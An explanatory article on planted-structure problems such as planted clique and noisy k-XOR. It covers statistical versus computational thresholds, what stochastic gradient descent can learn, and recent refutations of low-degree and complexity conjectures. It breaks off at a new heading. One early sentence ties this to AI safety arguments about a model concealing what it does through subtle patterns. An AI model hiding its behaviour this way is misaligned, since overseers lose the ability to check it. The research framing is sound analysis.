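# Can gradient descent find hidden structure that complexity theory says is hard to find?

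## Planted problems, thresholds and gradient descent

A planted problem is the task of finding a pattern that someone has hidden in random data. For example, someone might choose a few points in a random network and join every pair of them. The task is then to detect that the network is not purely random, or to identify the chosen points. Computer scientists and statisticians have studied such problems since the 1990s, in part because many of them can be solved by searching through every possibility but not by any known fast algorithm. The data contain enough information to determine the answer, but every known fast algorithm needs a much stronger pattern or far more data.

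Neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which changes a network's parameters in many small steps meant to lower its error. Gradient descent is a fast algorithm, so any true limit on fast algorithms also applies to it. How close it comes to those limits is less obvious and varies a good deal between problems. This matters for arguments in AI safety that rely on a model being unable to find a sufficiently subtle pattern, or unable to use one to conceal what it is doing.

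### Detection, recovery and the two thresholds

The formal set-up has two probability distributions. The null distribution is pure noise, and the planted distribution is the same noise with a structure inserted at random. In detection, an algorithm receives data from one of the two and must tell which. In recovery, it receives data from the planted distribution and must identify the structure. Wein's (2025) survey of the field, *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, distinguishes strong from weak detection. Strong detection means the chance of a mistake, whether a false alarm or a miss, shrinks to zero as the problem grows. Weak detection means only that the algorithm beats guessing by some fixed margin.

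Recovery is usually at least as hard as detection. Given an algorithm that recovers a fully connected set of k points, one can run it on any network and check whether the k points it returns are all connected. If they are, the network was planted. But a method that detects a hidden set can't always be used to recover it. If the set is only somewhat denser than its surroundings, counting all the connections in the network may reveal that the set exists, even in cases where no fast algorithm is known to find it.

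The standard example is the planted clique. It starts with a random graph on n vertices, in which each pair is joined by an edge with probability 1/2. Adding every missing edge among k randomly chosen vertices then turns them into a clique, a set in which every two vertices share an edge. Cliques also arise by chance, and in a large random graph the biggest has close to $2\log_2 n$ vertices. Exhaustive search can find a planted clique larger than this, but it can't reliably tell a smaller one from the cliques that arose by chance. So $2\log_2 n$ is the problem's statistical threshold, the signal strength (here the clique size) above which unlimited computing time is enough to find the structure.

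In this literature, an algorithm is "fast" if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that some fixed power of the input size bounds its running time. Exhaustive search for a clique near the statistical threshold is not fast, because it takes time of the form $n^{O(\log n)}$, where the exponent grows with n. The known polynomial-time algorithms all need a clique whose size is of the order of $\sqrt{n}$. This is the computational threshold, the signal strength below which researchers believe that no polynomial-time algorithm works. They can't yet prove this, because a proof would also show that P differs from NP, and Wein notes that the field has no tools for that.

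Wein calls the region between the two thresholds "possible-but-hard". *Notes on Computational-to-Statistical Gaps* (Bandeira, Perry and Wein, 2018) describes the same two thresholds for any problem with a signal-to-noise ratio. Solving the problem is statistically possible above one critical ratio, but efficient algorithms succeed only above a second, which is at least as high.

In a graph of 10,000 vertices, $2\log_2 n$ is 26.6, so a clique of about 27 vertices is findable in principle, but there are roughly $9\times10^{79}$ ways to choose 27 vertices from 10,000. Known fast algorithms need a clique on the order of $\sqrt{n}$, which is 100 here, and the constant in front of the square root depends on the algorithm. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026) reviews these constants and improves on them. An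 older message-passing method, whose running time is almost proportional to the size of the graph, works on cliques of about $0.61\sqrt{n}$ vertices or more. One of the paper's own algorithms, which runs in about the time needed to multiply two $n$-by-$n$ matrices, works on cliques of about $0.33\sqrt{n}$ vertices or more.

| Vertices n | Statistical threshold, $2\log_2 n$ | $0.33\sqrt{n}$ (Kunisky and Mao) | $0.61\sqrt{n}$ (message passing) | $\sqrt{n}$ |
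|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 27 | 33 | 61 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 40 | 332 | 607 | 1,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 53 | 3,320 | 6,066 | 10,000 |

The top row is only a rough guide to the gap. Kunisky and Mao also have a slower polynomial-time algorithm for cliques of about $0.21\sqrt{n}$, which at 10,000 vertices would mean 21 vertices, below the statistical threshold. This does not contradict the theorems, which describe what happens as n grows and give no exact guarantee at any one size. The lower rows show the gap better, because every constant multiple of $\sqrt{n}$ eventually far exceeds $2\log_2 n$. The conjecture concerns cliques that grow more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$.

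In many other planted problems, the scarce resource is data. The input is a list of labeled examples, and one hidden rule relates each example to its label. In the sparse parity problem, each example is a string of n random bits, and its label shows whether the number of 1s at k secret positions is odd or even. The null version has the same strings with coin-toss labels. Both thresholds are numbers of examples. The first is how many suffice with unlimited computing time, and the second is how many a fast algorithm seems to need. *Computational Complexity of Statistical Inference*, a workshop report by Bresler, Hopkins and colleagues, describes cases in which efficient algorithms require orders of magnitude more data than the information-theoretic minimum.

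### Gradient descent and its noise

Gradient descent adjusts parameters to reduce a quantity. For a neural network, this quantity is the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels, often as the squared difference. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter. Each step moves every parameter slightly against its slope, and then the procedure recomputes the slopes. A number called the learning rate controls the size of the steps. Gradient descent uses only local information, so if the loss is flat around the current parameters, the gradient doesn't indicate where a better setting lies, however good that setting is.

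Computing the slopes over all the data at every step is expensive, so in practice people use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a small batch of examples. In its plainest form the batch is a single example. If $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $\eta$ for the learning rate and $\ell$ for the loss, one step reads

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla \ell(\theta_{t-1}; x_t),$$

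where $x_t$ is the example drawn at step t. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, separate two ways of supplying the data. If every step draws a fresh batch of b examples, then T steps use up Tb of them. If every step goes back to the same m examples, the total stays at m. This looks like bookkeeping, but reusing examples can change what a network is able to learn.

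The population gradient is the gradient averaged over the whole distribution that the data come from. A batch of $b$ examples can only estimate it, with a random error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{b}$. With 10,000 examples, the error in each component of the gradient is about a hundredth of the typical spread between single examples. Detecting a component that is $s$ times the size of that spread therefore takes roughly $1/s^2$ examples.

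Hidden patterns tend to produce very small gradients. In *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, Barzilai and Shamir (2026) analyse labels that depend on the input only through a few hidden directions in a space of d dimensions. At the start of training, the network's weights have almost no overlap with those directions, and the population gradient stays close to zero as long as that remains true. Each step is then almost entirely noise, so the weights move roughly at random. A random walk in d dimensions has an overlap of only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ with any given direction, which is one hundredth for d = 10,000. Training fails because the landscape stays too flat for too long, not because of bad local minima, the more familiar worry about gradient descent.

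### Statistical queries and low-degree tests

Nobody can prove much about all polynomial-time algorithms, so theorists prove results about restricted classes instead. Two classes matter most for gradient descent and planted problems.

A statistical query (SQ) algorithm can ask only for averages over the data and never sees individual examples. *Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs* (2020) uses the computer scientist Michael Kearns's definition, in which a query consists of a function $\psi(x,y)$ of the input and the label, with values between −1 and 1, and a tolerance $\tau$. The reply may be any number within $\tau$ of the true average of $\psi$. The algorithm can do unlimited computation between queries, so a lower bound in this model concerns access to the data and only indirectly running time.

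A correlational statistical query (CSQ) algorithm has a narrower choice of queries. Each must have the form $\phi(x)\cdot y$, the label times some function of the input, so every reply is a correlation with the label. The algorithm cannot query the average of $\phi(x)\cdot y^2$, for example, or of any other expression that first transforms the label.

Training on the squared loss looks very much like this narrower kind of algorithm. Write $f_w(x)$ for the output of a network with parameters w. Then, as Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, point out, the population gradient splits into two parts:

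$$\nabla_w\,\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f_w(x)-y)^2\big] = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[y\,\nabla_w f_w(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[f_w(x)\,\nabla_w f_w(x)\big].$$

The second part contains no label, so anyone who knows the input distribution can compute it without learning anything about the hidden rule. All the gradient's information about the rule is in the first part. Each coordinate of that part is the average of the label times a function of the input, which is exactly a correlational query. Noise in the gradient acts as the tolerance $\tau$, and *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) gives gradient descent on the population squared loss, with noise added to the gradients, as an example of a CSQ algorithm. To turn a bound on the tolerance into a bound on the number of examples, theorists set $\tau$ equal to the sampling error, about $1/\sqrt{b}$ for a batch of size b, as *Learning sum of diverse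 features* (2024) does.

That last step is a rule of thumb, not a theorem. In the query model, an adversary may choose the error in each reply, within the tolerance, to hide the pattern. The error in a real batch comes only from the random choice of examples, and it can carry information. Barzilai and Shamir call the formal link between SGD and statistical queries "tenuous" and give cases in which the query model is too pessimistic. Wein makes the related point that SQ lower bounds rule out the usual way of proving that gradient descent works but don't prove that it fails.

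Abbe and colleagues quantify part of the difference by comparing the rounding error in the gradient with the batch size b. If the rounding is coarse and the batch is large, SGD can learn only what SQ algorithms can learn. If the rounding error is below $1/(8b)$, SGD can imitate any algorithm that learns from samples. For a batch of 1,000, this precision takes about thirteen binary digits. However, the imitation requires a network built for the purpose, so we can infer little from it about the networks people ordinarily train.

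The SQ model also requires a list of independent examples, so it doesn't cover planted clique, where the data is a single graph. Low-degree tests don't have this restriction. A low-degree test computes a polynomial of small degree in the data and outputs "planted" if the result is large enough. For a graph, each possible edge is a variable that equals 1 if the edge is present and 0 if not. The number of edges is then a polynomial of degree 1, and the number of triangles is a polynomial of degree 3, because checking for each triangle means multiplying three edge variables.

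Edge counting shows how such a test works and when it fails. In a random graph of 10,000 vertices, the number of edges averages about 25 million, with a standard deviation of about 3,500. Planting a clique on k vertices adds roughly $k(k-1)/4$ edges, because the coin tosses have already joined about half of the pairs. For k = 300 that is about 22,400 extra edges, more than six standard deviations, so the test succeeds. For k = 100 it is about 2,500, less than one standard deviation, and for k = 27 it is about 175, too few to distinguish from random variation. In the formal criterion, which generalises this comparison, a polynomial strongly separates the two distributions if the difference between its averages is far larger than its standard deviation under either.

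When all polynomials up to a certain degree fail at a problem, theorists predict that fast algorithms will fail too. The degree is usually about $\log n$ or slightly more, since polynomials of that degree can approximate many of the strongest known fast methods, including those that use the largest eigenvalue of a matrix. For the planted clique, the predicted threshold is a clique size of $\sqrt{n}$, where the known algorithms also stop working. But the method is a heuristic, and Mao (2026) proved its best-known general formulation false in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*. It also provides no rigorous results about trained networks; Barzilai and Shamir note that low-degree bounds generally do not carry over to SGD.

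### One data set, many examples, or a finished model

Writers often run together three situations that these results treat quite differently.

Sometimes gradient descent is run directly on a single data set. Suppose the data are one large matrix, made from a hidden list of plus and minus ones and then covered in noise. Bandeira and colleagues give each candidate list an energy, as physicists do for magnets, which is low if the products of pairs of its entries tend to agree in sign with the matching entries of the matrix. An algorithm can start from a random candidate and move downhill, toward lower energy. This search involves no network or training examples, and nothing it finds carries over to the next matrix. Kunisky and Mao list gradient descent on a function of this general kind among the methods that find planted cliques of order $\sqrt{n}$. The choice of function matters a great deal,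 though. Wein describes cases where the most obvious downhill search gets stuck on problems that other fast algorithms solve, and where a simple change to the function or the search space fixes it. The failure of one such search is therefore weak evidence that a problem is hard.

Training a network is different because gradient descent adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the average error over many examples. Bresler and colleagues treat energy landscapes as a core topic of their field and SGD-trained networks as a neighbouring subject, where the question is which structure in the data lets such a network learn, and from how many samples. What the network has to learn depends on the problem. In the parity problem, all the examples share one secret, so the network only has to learn that secret. If each example is instead a whole graph labelled "planted" or "random", the clique is in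 a different place each time, so the network has to learn a general procedure for detecting cliques.

After training, a language model can still read a data set in its prompt, reason about it at length, or write and run a program. Its parameters no longer change, so flat landscapes and batch noise no longer matter, and the SQ and CSQ bounds do not apply to what it does. For example, no SQ algorithm can efficiently learn parities of many bits, even without noise, but Gaussian elimination recovers the secret bits from noiseless data in polynomial time. A model that can write that program can solve the problem, even if its own training could not have taught it parities. The only remaining limits are its computing budget and those that apply to all polynomial-time algorithms.

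### Reaching and beating a limit

Ignoring constant factors and powers of $\log n$, gradient descent reaches a limit if it succeeds at about the signal strength or number of examples that the limit specifies. It misses the limit if it needs substantially more, such as a higher power of n, and beats it if it succeeds with substantially less. Any such comparison must name the limit, since a single problem may have several. For data with one hidden direction, *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) compares three minimum numbers of examples, one for any method at all, one for SQ algorithms and one for CSQ algorithms, which can differ greatly.

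Lee and colleagues trained a two-layer network on labels that are a polynomial in one hidden direction. For many such polynomials, the CSQ bound requires a number of examples that grows as a higher power of the dimension, but their network learned from a number roughly proportional to the dimension. It could do this because they used the same batch more than once. After the first step, the parameters already depend on the labels in that batch, so the second gradient contains the label inside a nonlinear function and the step is no longer a plain correlation. As is usual when a method beats a limit, the network did so by acting as a less restricted kind of algorithm, in this case an SQ algorithm, and it stayed within what SQ algorithms were already known to achieve.

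A training run with polynomially many steps on a network of polynomial size is a polynomial-time algorithm, so if one succeeded below the conjectured computational threshold, the conjecture would be false. That would be a discovery about fast algorithms in general, not about a special power of neural networks. An experiment at one graph size cannot establish this. A network that finds cliques of 50 vertices in graphs of 10,000 has gone below $\sqrt{n}$ by only a constant factor, which Kunisky and Mao's algorithms already do. The network would have to keep finding cliques whose size grows like a smaller power of n, such as $n^{0.4}$, as the graphs get larger, while the running time stays polynomial.

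## How well supported the conjectured thresholds are

Every computational threshold in this field is a conjecture, including the claim that no fast algorithm finds planted cliques much smaller than $\sqrt{n}$. The support comes from reductions between problems, theorems about restricted classes of algorithms, and long, unsuccessful searches for better algorithms. None of this rules out all fast algorithms, and since 2025 researchers have shown that the most widely used method of predicting these thresholds can fail.

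### Reductions, restricted classes and failed search

A reduction is a fast procedure that turns an instance of one problem, A, into an instance of another, B. If A is hard, B must be hard too, because a fast algorithm for B would also solve A. For planted problems, the procedure must also turn the random inputs of A into inputs with the distribution that B requires, which makes these reductions hard to design. Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, note that nobody can yet do this even between two versions of the same satisfiability problem, one with four variables per clause and one with three.

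Most reductions of this kind start from planted clique. Wein calls hardness derived from it perhaps the "gold standard", since a reader then needs to believe only one conjecture. Researchers have used it to argue for the hardness of sparse principal component analysis, which is the task of finding a direction of high variance that involves only a few coordinates. But the technique works mainly for problems that resemble planted clique. Other reductions start from worst-case problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers already assume to be hard. Both kinds of reduction establish hardness only on the assumption that the starting problem is hard.

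Theorems about restricted classes of algorithms need no such assumption. They prove that every algorithm in a class fails below the threshold, but an algorithm outside the class may succeed there. For example, in planted constraint satisfaction, where a hidden assignment satisfies a long list of random constraints, statistical query (SQ) algorithms need quadratically more constraints than the best known polynomial-time algorithms. Wein considers SQ bounds less reliable than low-degree bounds for locating exact thresholds, but thinks they seem dependable for the coarser question of whether a learning problem needs more than polynomially many samples.

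Sum-of-squares algorithms form a larger and seemingly more powerful class. For cliques, such an algorithm writes "this graph has a clique of k vertices" as a system of polynomial equations, then searches for a proof, using polynomials of degree at most d, that the system has no solution. The search takes time $n^{O(d)}$. Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in 2016 that it fails on random graphs when k is well below $\sqrt{n}$. Their theorem is about refutation, which means certifying that a random graph contains no large clique, and this can be harder than detecting a planted one. The thresholds for refutation and detection coincide for planted clique but differ for some other problems, where sum-of-squares does worse at detection than simpler methods.

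The different classes of algorithms often point to the same threshold, but they are not independent evidence for it. Low-degree tests grew out of the analysis of sum-of-squares, and under reasonable assumptions a low-degree lower bound converts into an SQ lower bound and vice versa. For at least one problem, described below, all of the classes give the wrong threshold.

The remaining evidence is that researchers have looked for better algorithms and failed to find them. In more than two decades, no one has found a fast algorithm that can handle substantially smaller cliques, and Buhai and colleagues call this "perhaps as strong an evidence of hardness as any". A new problem has no such history, so researchers usually compute the low-degree bound and rely on its record on other problems. That record is good. Wein lists dozens of models in which the bound is consistent with the best known algorithms.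 Cryptographers have also used low-degree bounds to argue that new encryption schemes are secure, and a wrong prediction could leave those schemes open to attack.

### Hopkins's conjecture and its noise condition

In his 2018 doctoral thesis, Samuel Hopkins turned this record into a precise conjecture. It uses a quantity called the low-degree advantage. For a planted distribution P and a null distribution Q, it is

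$$\mathrm{Adv}_{\le D}(P,Q)=\max_{f\,:\,\deg f\le D}\ \frac{\mathbb{E}_P[f]-\mathbb{E}_Q[f]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_Q[f]}}.$$

The fraction measures how far planting the structure shifts the average of f, in units of f's standard deviation on pure noise. The advantage is the largest such shift that any polynomial of degree at most D achieves. The edge-counting test described earlier is the case where f is the number of edges.

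For graphs, the conjecture has these hypotheses:

- Q is the uniform distribution, with a fair coin toss for each possible edge.
- P is symmetric, meaning that relabelling the vertices leaves the distribution unchanged.
- The advantage stays below some constant as n grows, for polynomials of degree up to $D=(\log n)^{1+c}$ with some fixed $c>0$.

Let $T_\varepsilon P$ be a noisy version of P in which each edge is replaced with probability $\varepsilon$ by a fresh coin toss. The conjecture's conclusion is that, for every fixed $\varepsilon>0$, no polynomial-time test strongly distinguishes $T_\varepsilon P$ from Q. Several later papers relied on a broader version that also covers slower algorithms. In that version, if the advantage stays bounded up to degree D, any successful test should need time of about $n^{D}$, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

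The symmetry condition is needed because Justin Holmgren and Wein used error-correcting codes in 2021 to construct counterexamples that lack symmetry. The noise condition comes from an older example, XOR-SAT, a problem with n unknown bits and m equations, each of which gives the sum of three of the bits modulo 2. In the planted version some hidden assignment satisfies every equation, and in the null version the right-hand sides are random bits. Low-degree tests fail when m is well below $n^{3/2}$, which is a million equations for n = 10,000. Yet Gaussian elimination, which adds equations together to remove unknowns, can distinguish the two versions once m is well above n, so 20,000 equations are enough. SQ and sum-of-squares bounds don't account for this algorithm either.

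A little noise makes elimination fail because errors accumulate as equations are added. If 1% of the right-hand sides are wrong, the right-hand side of a sum of 500 equations is correct with probability only about 0.00002 above one half. Researchers believe that XOR-SAT with a constant error rate is hard below $n^{3/2}$. Wein suggests that this "robust" threshold may be more meaningful than the true one.

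Lattice reduction is another exception. The Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász algorithm (LLL) finds unusually short vectors in a lattice. In 2021 Ilias Zadik, Min Jae Song, Wein and Joan Bruna used it to find a vector of plus and minus ones hidden in a random d-dimensional subspace of n-dimensional space. Low-degree methods need d to be well below $\sqrt{n}$, while LLL works for every d up to n − 1. Like elimination, LLL relies on exact relations and fails under very small amounts of noise.

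Hopkins's conjecture excludes both exceptions by adding noise to the planted distribution. In the planted clique problem, this noise resamples a fixed share of the edges, which removes some of the clique's own edges. So even if the conjecture were true, it would apply to a dense but incomplete hidden set and would not directly cover a perfect clique.

### A polynomial hidden in a graph

In May 2025 Buhai and colleagues disproved the broader version of the conjecture with an example that satisfies all its hypotheses. The example is a graph that hides the values of a random polynomial p, of degree less than m, over a finite field (a number system with finitely many elements, here about n). They pick about n/2 random points $\alpha_j$, compute $\beta_j=p(\alpha_j)$, and write each pair $(\alpha_j,\beta_j)$ in binary. They store the bits of each pair as edges between one vertex and a small group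 of special vertices. Coin tosses decide all other edges, and a random shuffle of the vertices hides which vertex is which.

Low-degree tests cannot detect this. If p is a random polynomial of degree less than m, its values at any m − 1 distinct points are independent and uniform. Any m − 1 edges of the graph are therefore independent fair coin tosses, and a test that combines fewer than m edges at a time has an advantage of exactly zero. The proof allows m to be as large as $n^{1-6\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the noise rate, so the conjecture would predict a running time close to exponential.

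The successful algorithm guesses which vertices are special and in what order, reads off the pairs, and looks for a polynomial that fits many of them. It does this with list decoding, a method from coding theory that returns every polynomial of degree at most m passing through more than $\sqrt{nm}$ of n given points, even if most of the points are wrong. Noise does limited harm because each pair occupies few bits. With 16,384 vertices, a pair takes about 28 bits, so if 1% of the edges are resampled, about three quarters of the pairs have none of their bits resampled.

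The algorithm spends nearly all its running time on the guessing. Choosing 28 vertices in order from 16,384 gives about $10^{118}$ possibilities, so nobody could run it at that size. Its running time grows as $n^{O(\log n)}$, which is much slower growth than the conjecture allowed but still faster than any polynomial, so it does not refute the polynomial-time form of the conjecture. For three-dimensional arrays with two very short sides, there are far fewer arrangements to try, and the same idea gives a polynomial-time test, but such arrays fall outside Hopkins's original setting.

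Buhai and colleagues also found a failure that doesn't involve codes. Their null distribution consists of symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues all lie between −1 and 0, and the planted distribution adds a single slightly positive eigenvalue. Computing the largest eigenvalue distinguishes the two in polynomial time, even after noise, but polynomials of degree up to roughly $n^{1/3}$ cannot. This was surprising because low-degree polynomials were expected to imitate eigenvalue methods. The standard way to do so is to raise every eigenvalue to a high even power $2t$ and add the results, so that the largest dominates. If ordinary eigenvalues have size at most 1 and the planted one has size $1+\gamma$, the planted one can be detected from the sum once $(1+\gamma)^{2t}$ exceeds $n$. For $n = 10,000$ and $\gamma=0.1$, a degree of about 100 is enough. For $\gamma=0.001$ the degree must exceed 9,000,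 and in the counterexample the gap between the planted eigenvalue and the rest shrinks as an inverse power of $n$. The example does not contradict Hopkins's conjecture itself, because the entries of the null distribution are not independent.

Buhai and colleagues think a vanishing advantage may still count as evidence of hardness, but they advise "significant caution" with new and little-studied problems, particularly in cryptography. They doubt that any single tractable heuristic will capture all efficient algorithms, and would rather see proofs of which algorithms a low-degree bound excludes. Jun-Ting Hsieh and colleagues have already proved one such result. They showed that if a planted distribution over strings of bits is unchanged by every reordering of the bits, then a vanishing advantage up to a high enough degree means the noisy problem is impossible to solve, even with unlimited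 computing time. Graph problems have less symmetry, because relabelling vertices moves edges only in groups.

### A counterexample with a fast test

Mao closed the remaining gap in July 2026 with a planted distribution on graphs that a test can detect in $O(n^2)$ time, about as long as it takes to read the graph.

In the example, each vertex i has a hidden label $v_i$, a string of bits whose length is of order $(\log n)^r$ for a fixed $r\ge 3$. The bits are the values, at one hidden point, of a fixed collection of polynomials of degree at most r in about $\log n$ binary variables. A random function B takes two labels and returns a bit, and it is linear in each label. Vertices i and j share an edge if $B(v_i,v_j)=1$. Again, a random shuffle hides which vertex received which label.

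A small set of edges touches only a few vertices, and Mao chose the labels so that every small group of them is linearly independent. The rule B then assigns independent coin tosses to those edges. Every test of degree up to order $(\log n)^{r-1}$ has zero advantage. For r = 3, this degree is of order $(\log n)^2$, which is more than the conjecture requires.

The successful test uses many vertices together. It takes a number of "anchor" vertices proportional to $\log n$, and about $\sqrt{n}$ others. For each of the others, it records which anchors are neighbours as a string of bits, then extends the string with products of up to a certain number of those bits. The extended strings become the columns of a matrix, and Gaussian elimination modulo 2 determines whether any column is a sum of others. In a random graph, there is no such column with high probability. In the planted graph, each recorded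 bit is a polynomial of degree at most $r$ in the vertex's hidden point, so each product is also a polynomial of fairly low degree. Polynomials of such low degree form a space with fewer dimensions than the matrix has columns, so some columns must be dependent.

Resampling spoils a column only if it hits one of that vertex's edges to the anchors. When the noise rate is a small enough constant, the intact columns still outnumber the dimensions of the space, so they are linearly dependent, and the spoiled columns cannot change that. The conjecture claimed hardness at every fixed noise rate, so an algorithm that succeeds at a small constant rate refutes it. Gaussian elimination again succeeds here, although the noise condition was meant to exclude it.

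Mao developed the example with OpenAI's models. According to GPT 5.4, an early form of the idea could not meet all the requirements. Discussions with GPT 5.6 led to the final construction, and GPT 6 helped reduce the running time from polynomial to linear in the input size. Mao suggests that a repaired conjecture should exclude algebraic structure that stays detectable after resampling, but leaves open how to state this exclusion naturally.

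Distributions like these don't arise in ordinary statistics, and neither disproof changes the threshold for planted clique or any other classical problem. The disproofs matter more when someone chooses the hidden structure deliberately, as a cipher designer does, because the structure can then be algebraic. They also concern fast algorithms in general, and neither paper shows that a network trained by gradient descent would discover list decoding or a rank test, although a model that can write and run programs could use either method.

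### Noisy k-XOR, where the amount of noise decides

The noisy k-XOR problem, also called sparse LPN, shows how far the heuristic can be trusted in a less artificial setting. It generalises XOR-SAT. Each equation gives the sum modulo 2 of k randomly chosen bits of an n-bit secret, and some of these sums are wrong. "Sparse" here refers to the equations, whereas in the sparse parity problem the secret involves only a few bits.

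When a constant share of the answers is wrong, low-degree predictions hold up well. Mao (2026), in *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic*, gives an algorithm that recovers the hidden bits in time $n^{D+O(1)}$ from about

$$\frac{n^{k/2}}{D^{k/2-1}\,b^2}$$

equations, leaving out factors that depend only on k. Here b is the bias, the amount by which right answers outnumber wrong ones as a share of the total, and D may grow slowly with n. The paper also proves that tests of degree D fail with substantially fewer equations. Both results have the same dependence on n, D and b, so the known algorithm and the prediction meet.

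The evidence changes when the error rate shrinks as n grows. Bangachev (2026), in *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem*, studies error rates of the form $n^{-\delta}$. Low-degree bounds predict hardness below $n^{k/2}$ equations at any noise level. Around that number, two equations start to involve exactly the same k bits, so subtracting one from the other leaves only noise. Larger groups of equations can also cancel. If the left-hand sides of L equations sum to zero, their answers sum to the total of L error bits. That total is almost always zero when L is well below $n^{\delta}$, whereas in the null version the answers are equally likely to sum to 0 or 1.

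Bangachev's algorithm finds such groups in two stages. It first sets aside a block of $n^{\delta}$ unknowns and keeps only the equations with exactly two unknowns outside the block. Each of these equations is treated as an edge in a graph, joining its two outside unknowns, and adding the equations around a short cycle cancels every unknown outside the block. Gaussian elimination then eliminates the remaining unknowns, of which there are at most $n^{\delta}$. An earlier method kept only equations that lay entirely inside the block, so it discarded more of the data.

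The table gives the number of equations needed when k = 5, as a power of n, ignoring arbitrarily small additions to the exponent.

| Error rate | Error rate at n = 10,000 | Earlier block method | Bangachev | Low-degree prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $n^{-0.5}$ | 1% | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| $n^{-0.7}$ | 0.16% | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| $n^{-0.8}$ | 0.06% | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| $n^{-0.9}$ | 0.03% | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

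At an error rate of $n^{-0.8}$, a fast algorithm needs about $n^{1.6}$ equations, fewer than the $n^{2.5}$ the heuristic predicts. Bangachev calls the low-degree and sum-of-squares bounds "meaningless" for this testing problem, because even simple algorithms lie outside the classes they cover. The sum-of-squares bound is still strictly correct, since it concerns refutation rather than testing. These results are also consistent with Hopkins's conjecture, which assumes a constant noise rate. But a low-degree bound is weak evidence that an algebraic pattern in nearly clean data is hard to find. No one has yet proposed a heuristic that properly accounts for the noise level.

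### The refutations of October 2026

The counterexamples above concern a method of prediction. In October 2026, AI models also overturned three long-standing assumptions about how quickly particular problems can be solved, two of them at once.

The 3SUM problem asks whether any three of $n$ given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes time of order $n^2$, and for decades researchers improved it only by logarithmic factors. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) asks for the distance between every two points in a network of $n$ points, and the textbook methods take time of order $n^3$. Many results in theoretical computer science assumed that the exponents 2 and 3 were optimal. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gives algorithms with exponents 1.9992 and 2.9995. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the underlying algorithm, which Alman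 and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened. Claude also verified the main results in the proof-checking language Lean.

The practical gain is tiny. Ignoring constant factors, the new 3SUM exponent saves less than 2% of the work for a billion numbers, and halving the work would take about $10^{376}$ numbers. The proof is more instructive. To show that a problem about triangles in sparse graphs was hard, researchers had reduced 3SUM and APSP to it. Claude's algorithm solves a lopsided version of the triangle problem faster than expected, and slightly modified versions of the same reductions turn it into faster algorithms for 3SUM and APSP. Reductions from planted clique work the same way, so a fast algorithm for a problem that planted clique has been reduced to would also find small cliques.

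The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each on three variables. Trying every assignment takes about $2^n$ steps. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that every algorithm needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case, for some constant $c>0$. On October 26, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had independently proved this false, meaning that for every such c, however small, some algorithm does better on large enough formulas. OpenAI's result also makes it possible to count the satisfying assignments in subexponential time, according to Самойлова (2026), in *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени*. Both companies published Lean proofs, but Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked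 by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's covers a weaker theorem than the one it announced. According to Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only above $10^{10000}$ variables, whereas the observable universe has roughly $10^{80}$ atoms.

None of the three refutations moves a known threshold for a planted problem. 3SUM and APSP already had polynomial-time algorithms, so slightly smaller exponents don't change which problems are solvable in polynomial time. The refutation of ETH does not make 3-SAT solvable in polynomial time, and Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, points out that it does not establish P = NP. A faster 3-SAT algorithm helps with any planted problem that can be written as a 3-SAT formula of similar size, but it only brings the time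 below exponential. Exhaustive search already solves planted clique much faster than that, in time $n^{O(\log n)}$.

The existing hardness arguments also don't rely on the refuted assumptions. The reductions that Wein surveys start from planted clique, its variants or lattice problems, not from 3SUM, APSP or ETH, and the SQ and low-degree lower bounds are theorems that assume none of these. The refuted assumptions do include one about "zero-weight k-cliques", but that is a different problem from planted clique, in which k is fixed and the weights on the clique's edges must add up to zero.

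However, the failure to find a better algorithm is now weaker evidence that none exists. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches without success, and many specialists regarded the triangle problem as one of the most reliably hard in their field. The $\sqrt{n}$ conjecture for planted clique also rests partly on failed attempts to find a better algorithm, and an equally small improvement would refute it. A polynomial-time algorithm that found cliques of order $n^{0.4999}$ would be enough, though at 100 million vertices, ignoring constants, it would lower the required clique size by only about 0.2%. Because low-degree tests provably fail at that size, the algorithm would have to use something they cannot reproduce, as the rank test does.

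## Finding a planted clique in a random graph

Since the 1990s, most progress on planted clique has lowered the constant in front of $\sqrt n$, the scale of clique size at which the known fast algorithms stop working.

### From highest degrees to tree counts

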